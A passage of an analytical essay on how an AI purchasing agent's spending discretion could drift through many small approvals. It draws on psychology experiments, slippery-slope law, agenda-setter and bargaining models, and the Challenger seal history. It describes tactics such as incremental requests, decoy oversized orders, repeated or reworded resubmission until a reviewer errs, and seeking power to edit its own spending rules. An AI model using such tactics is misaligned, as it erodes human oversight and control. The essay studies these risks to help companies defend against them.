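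Mistakes can move the edge back, so the premise that nothing does is false. Wu and colleagues found that people became significantly less willing to grant an AI agent permissions after it had made a mistake. Suppose one prepayment goes bad after every ten approvals, and the manager's edge falls by half each time. The edge then rises by only 8 percent per round of ten, and after thirty approvals it is about $12,600 instead of $100,600. A fall of 54 percent per round would cancel the rise.

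Corrections of this kind depend on someone noticing the mistake, and a lost deposit may not come to light for months. They also require an explicit permission that someone can change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few that let users edit or revoke permissions already granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did. Even where users can delete a standing permission from a list, the list doesn't include what a manager has got used to. The premise would be easier to defend in a weaker form, that the edge moves back less than it moves forward, which is enough for the argument.

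### When the agent deserves more discretion

All four premises could hold and the result could still be good. Perhaps $10,000 was too cautious a guess, all thirty suppliers delivered, and $100,600 is about right. The fact that nobody would have granted so much at once proves little, since employers sensibly allow people after a year's good work what they would have refused on the first day. A company that treated every change in the limit as harmful would keep its manager busy with harmless orders and never learn that the limit was too low.

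The objection is sound. The argument for erosion predicts where the edge will go, but whether it should be there depends on how the orders turned out. In the meantime, the company can ask whether anyone decided to move it. In a *decided widening*, someone with the authority to set the limit compares the old level with the new one and accepts the new one for reasons that he or she could give. The manager in the prepayment case made thirty decisions about orders, perhaps all of them sensible, but she compared each order only with a slightly smaller one and never compared $100,600 with $10,000.

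Making a deliberate decision doesn't guarantee a better limit than drift would, but it does require someone to look at the evidence for the new level, which may be thinner than the record suggests. Of the thirty clean prepayments, only the last ten were for more than $50,000. If one in four prepayments of that size went wrong, the company would still see ten good ones in a row about 6 percent of the time. The most recent ones, which are also the largest, may not have had time to go wrong yet. Schemes that let an agent earn authority have to cope with records like this.

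Someone who makes a concession can also set its limits. Before the Soviet note arrived in 1958, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said that he could accept East German officials at the Berlin checkpoints as agents of the Soviet Union, so long as access to the city remained free. George and Smoke credit Dulles with separating the interests the United States could concede from those it could not, though they think he should also have restated the American commitment. The manager could do something similar by approving $35,000 for suppliers whose work a colleague vouches for and saying that the old figure still applies to all others.

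A signed policy can formalize drift without anyone having decided to widen the limit. Suppose the finance department issues a new policy that sets the ceiling for prepayments at $100,000, "in line with current practice". The person who signed it may have looked only at current practice, which is what drifted. The widening was a decision if that person knew that the figure had been $10,000 seven months earlier and could have gone back to it.

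## How one approval affects the next verdict

The argument for erosion depends on the manager being more willing to approve a prepayment of $11,700 once she has approved one of $10,800. The first prepayment may make the second look less striking, or it may give her a reason to approve the second, as an earlier ruling does for a judge. Psychologists have studied how recent cases affect how the next one looks, and they have found shifts in both directions. Lawyers have thought more about how past decisions serve as reasons for later ones.

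### The jar experiments

The experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) come closest to the manager's situation. Participants saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve, they signed a statement that they believed the estimate was accurate to within 10 percent. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates.

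In the first study, participants earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 for approving a bad one. Approving an inflated $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents, so someone who knew it was inflated had almost no financial reason to approve or reject it. Later studies varied the pay.

| Study | People | How reviewers earned money | Inflated estimates approved after a gradual rise | After a sudden jump |
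|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, possible fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In the second study, participants switched to making their own estimates after two inflated rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. An estimate of $14 is within 10 percent of the truth only if the jar holds at least $12.73, so the typical member of the gradual group did not believe the figures that many in the group had approved. Gino and Bazerman argue that part of the effect was unconscious. In the third study, the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds versus 7.4) and completed fewer word fragments with words like "fraud".

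In the first study's gradual group, approval rose from 26 percent in round 11 to 61 percent in round 12, although the two estimates differed by one cent. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have been rewarding small transgressions or losing sensitivity to repeated ones. Neither idea explains why approval more than doubled at that point, since round 11 was just another 40-cent step for this group.

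The larger problem is that the finding has not held up. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors' page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino's co-author Bazerman reports that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had the raw data, and that he lacks what he would need to reproduce the published numbers. Gradual change may still affect reviewers, but the percentages in the table are not a sound basis for estimating how much.

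Bartoš, in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles and concluded that few of the findings would be likely to replicate and that many studies had probably gone unpublished. Experiments on people's own cheating disagree about whether small transgressions lead to larger ones. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that they do. According to a passage that Big Think quotes, about 60 percent of participants cheated for the largest payment after working up to it, compared with about 30 percent of those who had had no earlier chance to cheat. In the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, however, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they had the chance immediately than when they had first committed minor forms.

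Even a successful replication of the jar experiments would not fully establish the premise. The estimates rose whether or not participants approved them, so seeing inflated figures could have produced the whole effect. If exposure is enough, orders the manager refuses also weaken her judgement, and an agent that uses binary search to find the limit of what she will approve does more damage than her approvals alone would suggest.

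### Reviewers who become stricter

Better-supported research suggests that a reviewer may become stricter when bad proposals become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 percent to 6 percent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In a later version, neither a warning that blue dots would become rarer nor instructions to be consistent removed the effect. Adding a $10 prize for each of the five most consistent participants made the shift smaller but did not eliminate it.

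In the last of their seven studies, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The experimenters used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

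A purchasing agent that learns to avoid refusals produces the same change in what its reviewer sees. In January, perhaps a third of the orders the manager reviews are plainly bad, and by June almost none are. This evidence suggests she will start refusing orders she would have approved in January.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the shift with colours. How similar the colours seemed to people also changed, so the effect may not be limited to their choice of words. However, Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies of body size in which the shift seems to occur in judgements of women but not of men.

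### Fewer bad orders or larger orders

Levari also found the opposite effect. In one study, blue dots rose from 6 to 50 percent of the dots shown, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue. Similarly, if bad proposals become common, a reviewer may stop seeing the milder ones as bad. Both results make sense if people judge a case by comparing it with other recent cases.

Albrecht and Spektor discuss an influential theory of this kind, the psychologist Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*. It holds that people judge how extreme a case is partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest cases they have met, and partly by how many of those cases rank below it. For an order of size s,

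judged size = w × (s − smallest) / (largest − smallest) + (1 − w) × (share of orders below s)

where w is the weight on the range. When orders are spread evenly, the two parts are equal and the weight makes no difference.

In the first quarter, the manager saw orders from new suppliers spread evenly from $10,000 to $60,000, and refused those above $30,000, which is 40 percent of the way up the range. If she judged orders only by comparing them with each other, she would keep refusing any order more than 40 percent of the way up the current range.

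| Orders she now sees | Her new edge |
|---|---|
| $10,000 to $60,000, as before | $30,000 |
| $10,000 to $28,000, because the agent avoids refusals | $17,200 |
| $15,000 to $90,000, because every order is half as large again | $45,000 |

The same habit of comparison makes her stricter when the worst orders disappear and more lenient when all orders grow. The exact figures are too extreme, because a manager who judged like this would refuse 60 of every hundred orders forever. She can also read a dollar amount and remember that her old limit was $30,000, which is harder to do with a shade of purple. The effect should be stronger for a word like "unusual".

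In the earlier example, the manager's cutoff rose to $45,000 while the agent kept all its orders below $28,000. Comparing new orders with recent ones would have lowered her cutoff, so the rise would need another explanation, such as pressure from colleagues or fatigue from approving requests all day.

The agent that asks for 8 percent more each time does not obviously benefit from comparison either. Each of its prepayments is the largest the manager has seen, and so should look extreme. She is more likely to approve the order if she asks only whether it differs much from the last one she approved. Gino and Bazerman call this the *induction mechanism*, a term they take from Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick. An accepted act becomes the benchmark, and anything only slightly different is acceptable too. NASA's shifting standard for space shuttle damage is a well-known case that looks like this.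 The idea is plausible even though the jar experiments no longer support it. Comparison starts to help the agent if other orders grow alongside its own, for instance because the company runs twenty agents and all of them are gradually asking for more.

An occasional outrageous proposal can also help an ambitious agent. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 paper by Levari in which the shift shrank or disappeared when the rarer category also came to include more extreme cases. A manager who sees few bad orders may stay lenient if one of them is for $400,000, because a $40,000 order then looks moderate. The agent could submit such an order as a decoy and accept one refusal.

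Whether the change is gradual seems to matter less than one might expect. Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots in steps for some students and all at once for others, and found no significant difference in the resulting shift. With only 37 students in three groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Even in the jar experiments, people who faced a sudden jump approved 3 percent of the first inflated estimates and 37 percent of the sixth. If that pattern is real, an agent can skip the small steps, make a large request, accept the refusal, and keep making requests of that size until they look normal.

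### What the reviewer hears about results

For decades, studies of people looking for rare targets had found the opposite of what Levari found. In a simulated baggage check, for example, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 percent to 2 percent. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that the result depends largely on whether people learn if they were right.

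Participants judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in each set the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent. The main results cover 51 people. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in Levari's experiments. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and sometimes failed to identify even the bluest ones.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict about the word, and compensate. People with feedback learn that blue is rare and that most of their mistakes are false alarms. A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots and gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback session first did not widen the category afterwards.

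A finance manager is in neither position, because she hears, often late, how approved orders turn out, but nothing about how refused ones would have. Lyu's participants became more lenient after feedback that mostly told them of false alarms, which the manager hears about only through complaints from people who wanted the parts. But a long run of approved orders that arrive on time may teach her that bad ones are rare. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of delayed or partial feedback still need testing, so it is unclear whether she would become more lenient or stricter. If she becomes more lenient, an agent's good record could make her less likely to catch its rare bad order.

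An AI reviewer may react differently again. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort cases into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. On a test set with the same imbalance, the network correctly identified nearly all the common cases but only 61 percent of the rare ones, because it tended to put doubtful cases in the common category. They note that training for overall accuracy generally has this effect unless someone corrects for it. The network's memory layer had a single unit, so the result is weak evidence about modern language models, but a company that trains a reviewer mostly on approvals should check whether it still refuses any proposals.

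### Precedent as a reason

A manager can also follow an earlier approval knowingly. In a law-review article, *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) describes many ways in which one decision can make a later one more likely, only some of which involve poor reasoning. None of them makes the later decision certain. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal article on slippery slope arguments, likewise stresses that accepting one argument can make the next more likely but not inevitable.

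The first approval may change people's attitudes. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of the article's serialization on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes an "is-ought heuristic" in which people infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on those reasons. A new finance manager who finds a $35,000 prepayment in the file may well infer that the company considers such payments safe.

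This inference is sensible if her predecessor investigated the supplier, but not if the predecessor was also relying on the file. If nine of ten approvals copied the first, only one was an independent judgement, though the agent can cite all ten. People also draw inferences from what they assume was the reason for a decision, and they may assume the wrong one. If the manager approved $35,000 because the production line was about to stop, and the file records only "approved", later readers will probably assume she approved of the supplier or the amount.

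Volokh's *small change tolerance* covers decisions that people let pass because each change seems too small to fight over. The manager may see that the new order is $900 larger than the last and still feel that objecting would be petty. Gino and Bazerman, by contrast, claimed to find that people fail to notice such changes. Highlighting the $900 in red would help a manager who had overlooked it, but not one who had decided it was too small to argue about. The second manager needs to see how much the small changes have already added up to.

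A manager who wants to treat suppliers equally can end up approving prepayments she would rather not make. Suppose she would prefer to prepay no new suppliers, but thinks it unfair to pay one firm in advance and refuse another just like it. She ranks "none" first, "all" second and "some" last. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked, because the middle option ranks below both extremes. Once a colleague covering for her has approved one prepayment, "none" is no longer available, so she moves to "all" without changing her ranking.

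The second supplier may have a claim to equal treatment, and a human buyer would reasonably resent being refused what a colleague was granted. But an inconsistent verdict doesn't seem to harm the AI purchasing agent, except by making verdicts harder to predict. When the agent argues that the manager approved the same thing last month, the manager can look for a relevant difference between the two cases. She can also conclude that last month's approval was a mistake, without having wronged the agent.

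A middle position can also collapse because it is too much work to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes how the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception in free-speech law, partly because the test for obscenity was so difficult to apply. A rule that allows prepayments only to suppliers "whose work a colleague can vouch for" has the same weakness. Someone has to find the colleague and decide whether to trust the recommendation, and when that person is busy, it is easier to approve the prepayment without checking.

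Promises to stop are not much protection. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said that its concern was minors' access to cigarette machines and that there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* cites this alongside a later report that the commission had banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The official's assurance was a poor guide to what the commission would do later. The two reports do not show that the first measure caused the second, since opinion about smoking was changing anyway, and many people would welcome the result.

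### Precedents that hold a limit

Refusals are precedents too. If the file contains an approval at $35,000 and a refusal at $37,000, the next manager can cite the refusal against a request for $40,000, which she could not do if the company decided each order afresh. Courts use precedent largely to keep the law stable, and a company could use it to prevent drift, though whether this works depends on what goes into the file.

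The file of past decisions has to contain refusals, but these become rare once an agent learns to avoid them. Every precedent anyone can find then favours granting the request, so even an agent that searches the file honestly will present a one-sided case. Old refusals therefore need to stay easy to find, and an occasional probe that is refused has lasting value because it gives later reviewers a refusal to cite.

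The verdicts also need reasons that distinguish one case from another. Without them, "treat like cases alike" supports both approving and refusing a request for $36,000, which is as close to the approved $35,000 as to the refused $37,000. If the manager wrote that she approved the first because a colleague had worked with the supplier, and refused the second because nobody had, it is easy to tell which one the new request resembles. Such a reason is also harder to stretch than an amount. An agent can ask for 2 percent more money, but a colleague either has worked with the supplier or hasn't, though the agent can offer weaker and weaker evidence that one has.

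Later reviewers must then apply the written reason itself. If they approve an order because it resembles the last approved one, which resembled the one before, the reason soon stops mattering. Someone also needs the authority to declare an approval a mistake, since otherwise every careless approval remains a precedent for the next. A court can overrule its own decisions, but a manager who fears looking inconsistent may not feel able to reverse an earlier approval.

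A firm limit further out can make approvals near the current edge safer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* treats constitutions as such limits. People may reject a sensible measure because they fear what will follow it, and a constitutional bar on the feared result lets them accept the measure. If the payment system blocks every prepayment above $50,000 to a new supplier, and the manager cannot lift the block, she can approve $35,000 on its merits. A company that wants to probe can use the same protection, but it works only if the person who can move the limit does not decide the daily requests.

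The premise that each approval loosens the limit is therefore too strong. The better experiments suggest that when an agent stops sending bad orders, the manager becomes stricter, at least if she hears little about results. She is more likely to become lenient when the general level of requests rises, and refused orders can raise that level as well as approved ones. Approvals also influence her as precedents, mainly when she cannot say how the next request differs from the last one she granted. The argument for erosion depends on whether a tenth approval moves a reviewer as far as the first did, but none of these experiments measured that.

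## Can a consistent reviewer be moved by small steps?

Suppose approvals have no effect on the manager's judgement. She knows how much discretion she would like the agent to have, and she compares each proposal with what she will have if she refuses. Economists and political scientists have studied reviewers like this, mostly voters and legislators, for decades. Their models show what else must be true for small steps to move her.

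The leapfrogging game of Ali and colleagues builds on a simpler model of local votes on public spending, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district gets a fallback amount that the law prescribes. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the *setter* because the official sets the agenda by making the only proposal.

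The model is easiest to follow with a single reviewer. Let v be the budget she would like best and q the *status quo*, the budget that stays in force if she refuses. Assume that she minds $1,000 too much exactly as much as $1,000 too little, and that she says yes when she is indifferent. If q is below v, she accepts a proposal x whenever it is no further from her ideal than the status quo is:

|x − v| ≤ |q − v|, which means q ≤ x ≤ 2v − q

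Say the purchasing agent has a monthly budget of $30,000 and the manager thinks $50,000 would be right. She would much rather have $50,000, but nobody has offered her that, so she will approve anything up to $70,000, which to her is no worse than $30,000.

If the agent takes a small step and asks for $40,000, she approves. The most she will approve next then falls to $60,000, because refusing would leave the budget at $40,000, which she prefers to the previous budget.

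| Budget in force | Most she will approve next |
|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 |
| $30,000 | $70,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $45,000 | $55,000 |
| $50,000 | No increase |
| $70,000 | No increase |

Once the budget reaches $70,000, the reviewer rejects anything higher because it would be further from her ideal of $50,000. The gap between the budget and her ideal starts at $20,000, and she never approves a change that widens it, so it can't grow however many steps the agent takes or however small they are. More generally, a reviewer with stable preferences who approves only what she likes at least as well as the current arrangement cannot end up with something she would have refused at the start.

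According to the argument for erosion, she does exactly that when she approves a $100,600 prepayment she would have refused in the first week. If she is consistent, something else must be moving her. An agent that knew what she would approve and wanted the biggest possible budget would ask for $70,000 immediately instead of working up to it, because each modest request along the way lowers the most it can get.

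Oregon's school districts provide some evidence that a better fallback, should a proposal be rejected, reduces the proposer's advantage. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its budget was often left with little or no money. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The study was not specifically about small steps.

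A well-meaning company could get this wrong by resetting the agent's budget to zero every January so that the manager has to justify it afresh. If she can only say yes or no, the reset raises the most she will approve from $70,000 to $100,000. Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned that "zero-base" reviews of government programmes might strengthen the agencies under review.

The falling edge applies to approvals that last, such as a budget, a ceiling or a standing permission. With a consistent reviewer, one-off approvals, such as a single order for parts, don't move the edge. If the manager refuses an order next week, the company goes without those parts, whatever she approved this week.

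### When refusing has a price

Small steps start to work if the manager dislikes refusing. Suppose a refusal bothers her as much as having the budget $2,000 further from her ideal, and call this cost c. If she looks only at the present request, she now accepts x whenever

|x − v| ≤ |q − v| + c

Starting from $30,000, she will approve $72,000 instead of $70,000. With $72,000 in force, a refusal would leave her $22,000 from her ideal and with an argument on her hands, so she approves $74,000, and then $76,000. If the agent always asks for the most she will accept, the nth budget she approves is

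2v − q + nc

and the fifteenth is $100,000. She would have refused $76,000 at the outset, so the agent gets further by creeping than by any single request. The same arithmetic describes Volokh's small change tolerance, if she thinks $2,000 is too little to fight over.

The manager mistakenly compares an argument that ends today with a budget increase that continues. If a refusal is as bad as one month with an extra $2,000, and she considers the next twelve months, she will accept steps of only about $167. The budget then grows one-twelfth as fast, but it still grows. The growth stops if she also counts the later requests, as the defender in Maass's model does. Refusing every month is as bad for her as spending an extra $2,000 a month, while giving way means spending an extra $2,000 the first month, then $4,000, then $6,000.

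An AI agent should be easier to refuse than a colleague, since it won't resent the refusal. Most of the remaining difficulty is practical, because someone needs the parts and someone has to explain why they are not coming.

### Asking until a mistake

A reviewer can also be consistent on average and still make mistakes. Suppose the manager lets 5 percent of excessive proposals through by accident, and approvals are permanent. If her verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty excessive proposals passes is

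1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

At the 40 percent error rate in Yan's experiment, five proposals would be enough. The agent only has to keep proposing and doesn't need to understand the manager's psychology.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that reviews are independent. If the manager always misses one particular kind of excess and always catches the rest, sending her the same proposal fifty times achieves no more than sending it once. Rewording it might achieve more, particularly if the reviewer is a language model whose verdict depends on the phrasing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the company's rules about resubmission.

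Small steps help the agent if the reviewer is much more likely to miss small excesses than large ones. Suppose the reviewer misses a $2,000 excess one time in five and a $20,000 excess one time in a hundred. The agent then needs about fifty attempts on average to gain $20,000 in ten small steps, and about a hundred to gain it in one. If the reviewer missed the $20,000 excess one time in twenty, gaining it in one step would take only about twenty attempts, and the agent would do better to request the full amount at once.

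### Concessions that shift power

In all these cases the manager can refuse the tenth request as easily as the first. Fearon (1996) examines what happens when each concession makes the next refusal harder, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, two states divide a territory. In each period the first state announces a new division, and the second accepts it or goes to war. War eliminates one side, and each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held beforehand.

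Let c be the second state's cost of fighting, measured so that holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, and let δ be the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. If neither side minds risk and each side's chance of victory equals its share of the land, the first state gains an extra share of

c(1 − δ)²

in every period until the second has nothing. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, that is 1 percent per period. A state that begins with half the territory loses it all in fifty periods, and it can see this coming from the start. It still gives way every time, because no single slice is worth a war.

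Foresight does make the second state more stubborn. If land had no effect on military strength, the state would concede 10 percent at once and nothing afterwards. When land does affect strength, it concedes only 1 percent at a time, but it can never credibly stop.

For a company, the counterpart of war would be to take the agent out of service and go back to buying by hand. Each time the company gives the agent more discretion, going back may become harder, as experienced buyers leave and suppliers connect their systems to the agent. How far the process goes depends on how fast the company comes to rely on the agent. In Fearon's model, if ten points of territory change the odds of victory by only five points, the same figures for cost and patience lead to a stable division, with 70 percent for the first state. If ten points of territory change the odds by more than ten points, the side that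 starts clearly ahead eventually takes everything or nearly everything. A company that keeps a few buyers who know the suppliers in effect reduces how much each concession weakens it.

Each concession also has to be small. If territory can be divided only into fixed pieces, a patient enough state refuses to give up even one, and the result is either a frozen border or a war. The same can happen when a small piece of land brings a sudden jump in military advantage, and Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example. Permission to edit its own spending rules might give the purchasing agent a similar jump. Granting it does no immediate harm, but afterwards the agent no longer needs to ask the manager for approval.

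### Reviewers who look ahead

A reviewer with a veto can sometimes gain from a long series of proposals. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studies a committee of three, one of whom has a veto, that repeatedly divides a fixed sum. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. It passes if the veto holder and at least one other member approve, and otherwise the previous division stands. Nunnari describes an equilibrium in which the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, however small the veto holder's initial share.

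This happens because the veto holder needs only one other vote. Once one of the other two has nothing, the veto holder can buy that member's support with a small payment and take the rest from the other. From then on the veto holder accepts no reduction, so the share works like a ratchet. Nunnari tested the model on 96 students, who divided the equivalent of $2 in each round. The veto holder's share rose over time, and once it reached two thirds it stayed at or above that level in the next round at least 97 percent of the time. (More even divisions lasted longer than the theory predicted.)

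The veto holder makes these gains by proposing as well as refusing. If the other two make all the proposals, the veto holder keeps exactly the initial share in the equilibria Nunnari considers most plausible. A finance manager who only answers requests is in much the same position. The agent can't take away what she has, but she has no way to win back what she loses by mistake. She also deals with only one agent, so she can't play two rivals off against each other.

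Foresight can also lead a reviewer to refuse proposals that would benefit her. In *Policy Reform* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017), two players start with nothing and look for improvements over many rounds. Each round brings a random proposal that would make both better off than they are now, and it takes effect if both agree. A player may still refuse, because every approval leaves less room for later gains, and neither player will afterwards accept a change that takes back what she has won.

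A player who expects, allowing for delay, to receive a third of whatever gains remain should refuse any proposal that gives her less than a third of the joint gain. Acharya and Ortner's formulas give a third for both players when δ is 0.9 and all possible improvements are equally likely. The manager then turns down a proposal worth 10 to the other side and 4 to her, although it would make her better off, but accepts one worth 10 to the other side and 6 to her. Under this rule, the two players between them reject two out of three proposals that would help them both.

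On a graph, the acceptable proposals form a cone whose tip is the present arrangement. Each approval moves the tip, and the new cone lies inside the old one. Early approvals therefore narrow the range of later outcomes that both sides will accept, whereas the argument for erosion depends on their widening it. As the players become more patient, the cone gets thinner, until they accept only proposals that divide the gain in one fixed proportion. Progress becomes very slow, but the delay hardly matters to extremely patient players.

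Changing circumstances give a reviewer another reason to refuse. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models two parties whose preferences shift over time, where a policy stays in force until both agree to change it. A 2011 draft of the paper gives the example of public spending in a recession. Conservatives may want spending to rise for now, yet vote against the increase because they expect liberals to block a return to the old level when the economy recovers. Liberals may refuse cuts in a boom because they expect conservatives to block a return to higher spending when the boom ends.

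A finance manager might reason the same way about a parts shortage. Suppose a higher ceiling would save her $3,000 this month and cost her $1,000 in every normal month. She expects the shortage to last a month, but thinks other departments would come to rely on the higher ceiling and keep it in place for a year. She would gain $3,000 this month and lose $11,000 over the next eleven, so she refuses. If the increase expired at the end of the month, she would approve it.

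Each side's defensive voting makes disagreement more likely, which gives the other side more reason to be defensive. In a numerical example from their 2010 draft, Dziuda and Loeper describe two parties that want the same policy 64 percent of the time but stop agreeing to any change as they become very patient. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper conclude that such gridlock is possible even between parties with almost identical preferences.

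A manager who has read about salami tactics could end up like this, refusing a sensible $12,000 order because of what the agent might ask for in the spring. Dziuda and Loeper's draft recommends *sunset clauses*, which return a policy to a fixed fallback after a set time, so that people can vote on the case in front of them. Romer and Rosenthal's model gives a reason to choose the fallback with some care. If the company can't buy anything once a permission expires, the manager may renew it on almost any terms.

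### When several people review

A committee can be less consistent than any of its members. Suppose three department heads decide by majority how to divide $100,000 of spending authority among themselves and the agent, and only the agent makes proposals. Each head votes for any division that gives their own department more.

| Division | Head A | Head B | Head C | Agent | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
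| At the start | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | |
| After the first vote | $35,000 | $35,000 | $0 | $30,000 | A and B |
| After the second vote | $0 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | B and C |
| After the third vote | $5,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $85,000 | A and C |

Each proposal benefited everyone who voted for it, yet after three votes all three heads are far worse off than at the start. These heads are short-sighted, but foresight may not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a broad class of problems, including how to divide a sum, an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals gets her favourite outcome from any starting point. This holds even though the voters anticipate what is coming and she cannot commit in advance to later proposals.

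The trick works only if the proposals divide something among the heads. If the heads vote only on a single number, such as the agent's total budget, Romer and Rosenthal's result applies, and no increase can win a majority once the budget reaches the middle head's preferred level. A company could also require all three heads to approve. If each accepts only changes that leave his or her department no worse off, no department can end up below its starting point. The drawback is more deadlock. In Dziuda and Loeper's analysis, requiring more people to agree directly raises the chance of disagreement and also makes each person vote more defensively.

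### Where the models fit AI agents badly

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) says the model he devised with Romer "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Some of that structure fits a purchasing agent, which makes the proposals while the manager often has time only to say yes or no. Other parts fit less well.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter always wants a larger budget, and defended this as a fair description of officials who sincerely believe in their service. An AI agent that buys only what the company needs doesn't fit this assumption, and one that asks for more out of habit might not follow the strategy that would get it the largest budget.

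The original model also assumes that everyone knows what a proposal would do. In practice, the manager may learn about an order mainly from the agent's own description, so the agent can change what she will approve without making her inconsistent. If it persuades her that the right budget is $60,000 rather than $50,000, the most she will approve rises from $70,000 to $90,000. As long as the status quo is below her ideal, every $1,000 added to her ideal raises that limit by $2,000. The higher limit is appropriate if the agent has shown that it buys well. If she raises it because of a summary that is merely persuasive, she has been just as reasonable, but the company is worse off.

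Software can also make requests far faster than a legislature or a government. In Fearon's model this hardly matters, because ten times as many rounds in a month would make each slice roughly a tenth as large. But if each refusal is a nuisance, or each verdict might be a mistake, the agent gains more as it makes more requests. I suspect these two mundane mechanisms matter more for AI agents than the strategic ones, since they work even if the agent has no strategy.

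The largest difference, which favours the company, is that the finance manager can usually open the settings and cut the agent's budget to $50,000 whenever she likes. A voter in Oregon could not propose a smaller school budget, and Fearon's losing state cannot take back a slice of land without a war. The manager could undo a mistaken approval in a minute, but she has to think of it herself, because an agent trying to get a larger budget will never propose the cut to her.

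## Normalization of deviance in the shuttle programme and the 737 MAX

In the early 1980s, hot gas repeatedly damaged a seal on the space shuttle. Each time, NASA reviewed the damage and approved the next launch, although it could have stopped flights at any point to redesign the seal. On January 28, 1986, the seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the *normalization of deviance*, a process in which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standard through a series of decisions that each make sense to the people making them.

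The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was meant to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but the basic design stayed the same.

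### The five-step cycle

Vaughan found the same sequence repeating in the record. A signal of danger appeared, someone officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each new round started from the risk accepted in the last. The cycle is easy to follow on three flights, whose NASA codes do not run in order.

| Step | Flight 41-B, February 1984 | Flight 51-C, January 1985 | Flight 51-B, April 1985 |
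|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of danger | Gas erodes a primary ring in a booster joint by 0.040 inches | Soot gets past the primary rings in two booster joints, and heat reaches a secondary ring | Gas erodes a primary ring at the nozzle by 0.171 inches and the secondary ring by 0.032 |
| Acknowledgement | Thiokol files a problem report | The booster project's manager urgently requests a history of all such damage | The manager puts a formal "launch constraint" on later flights |
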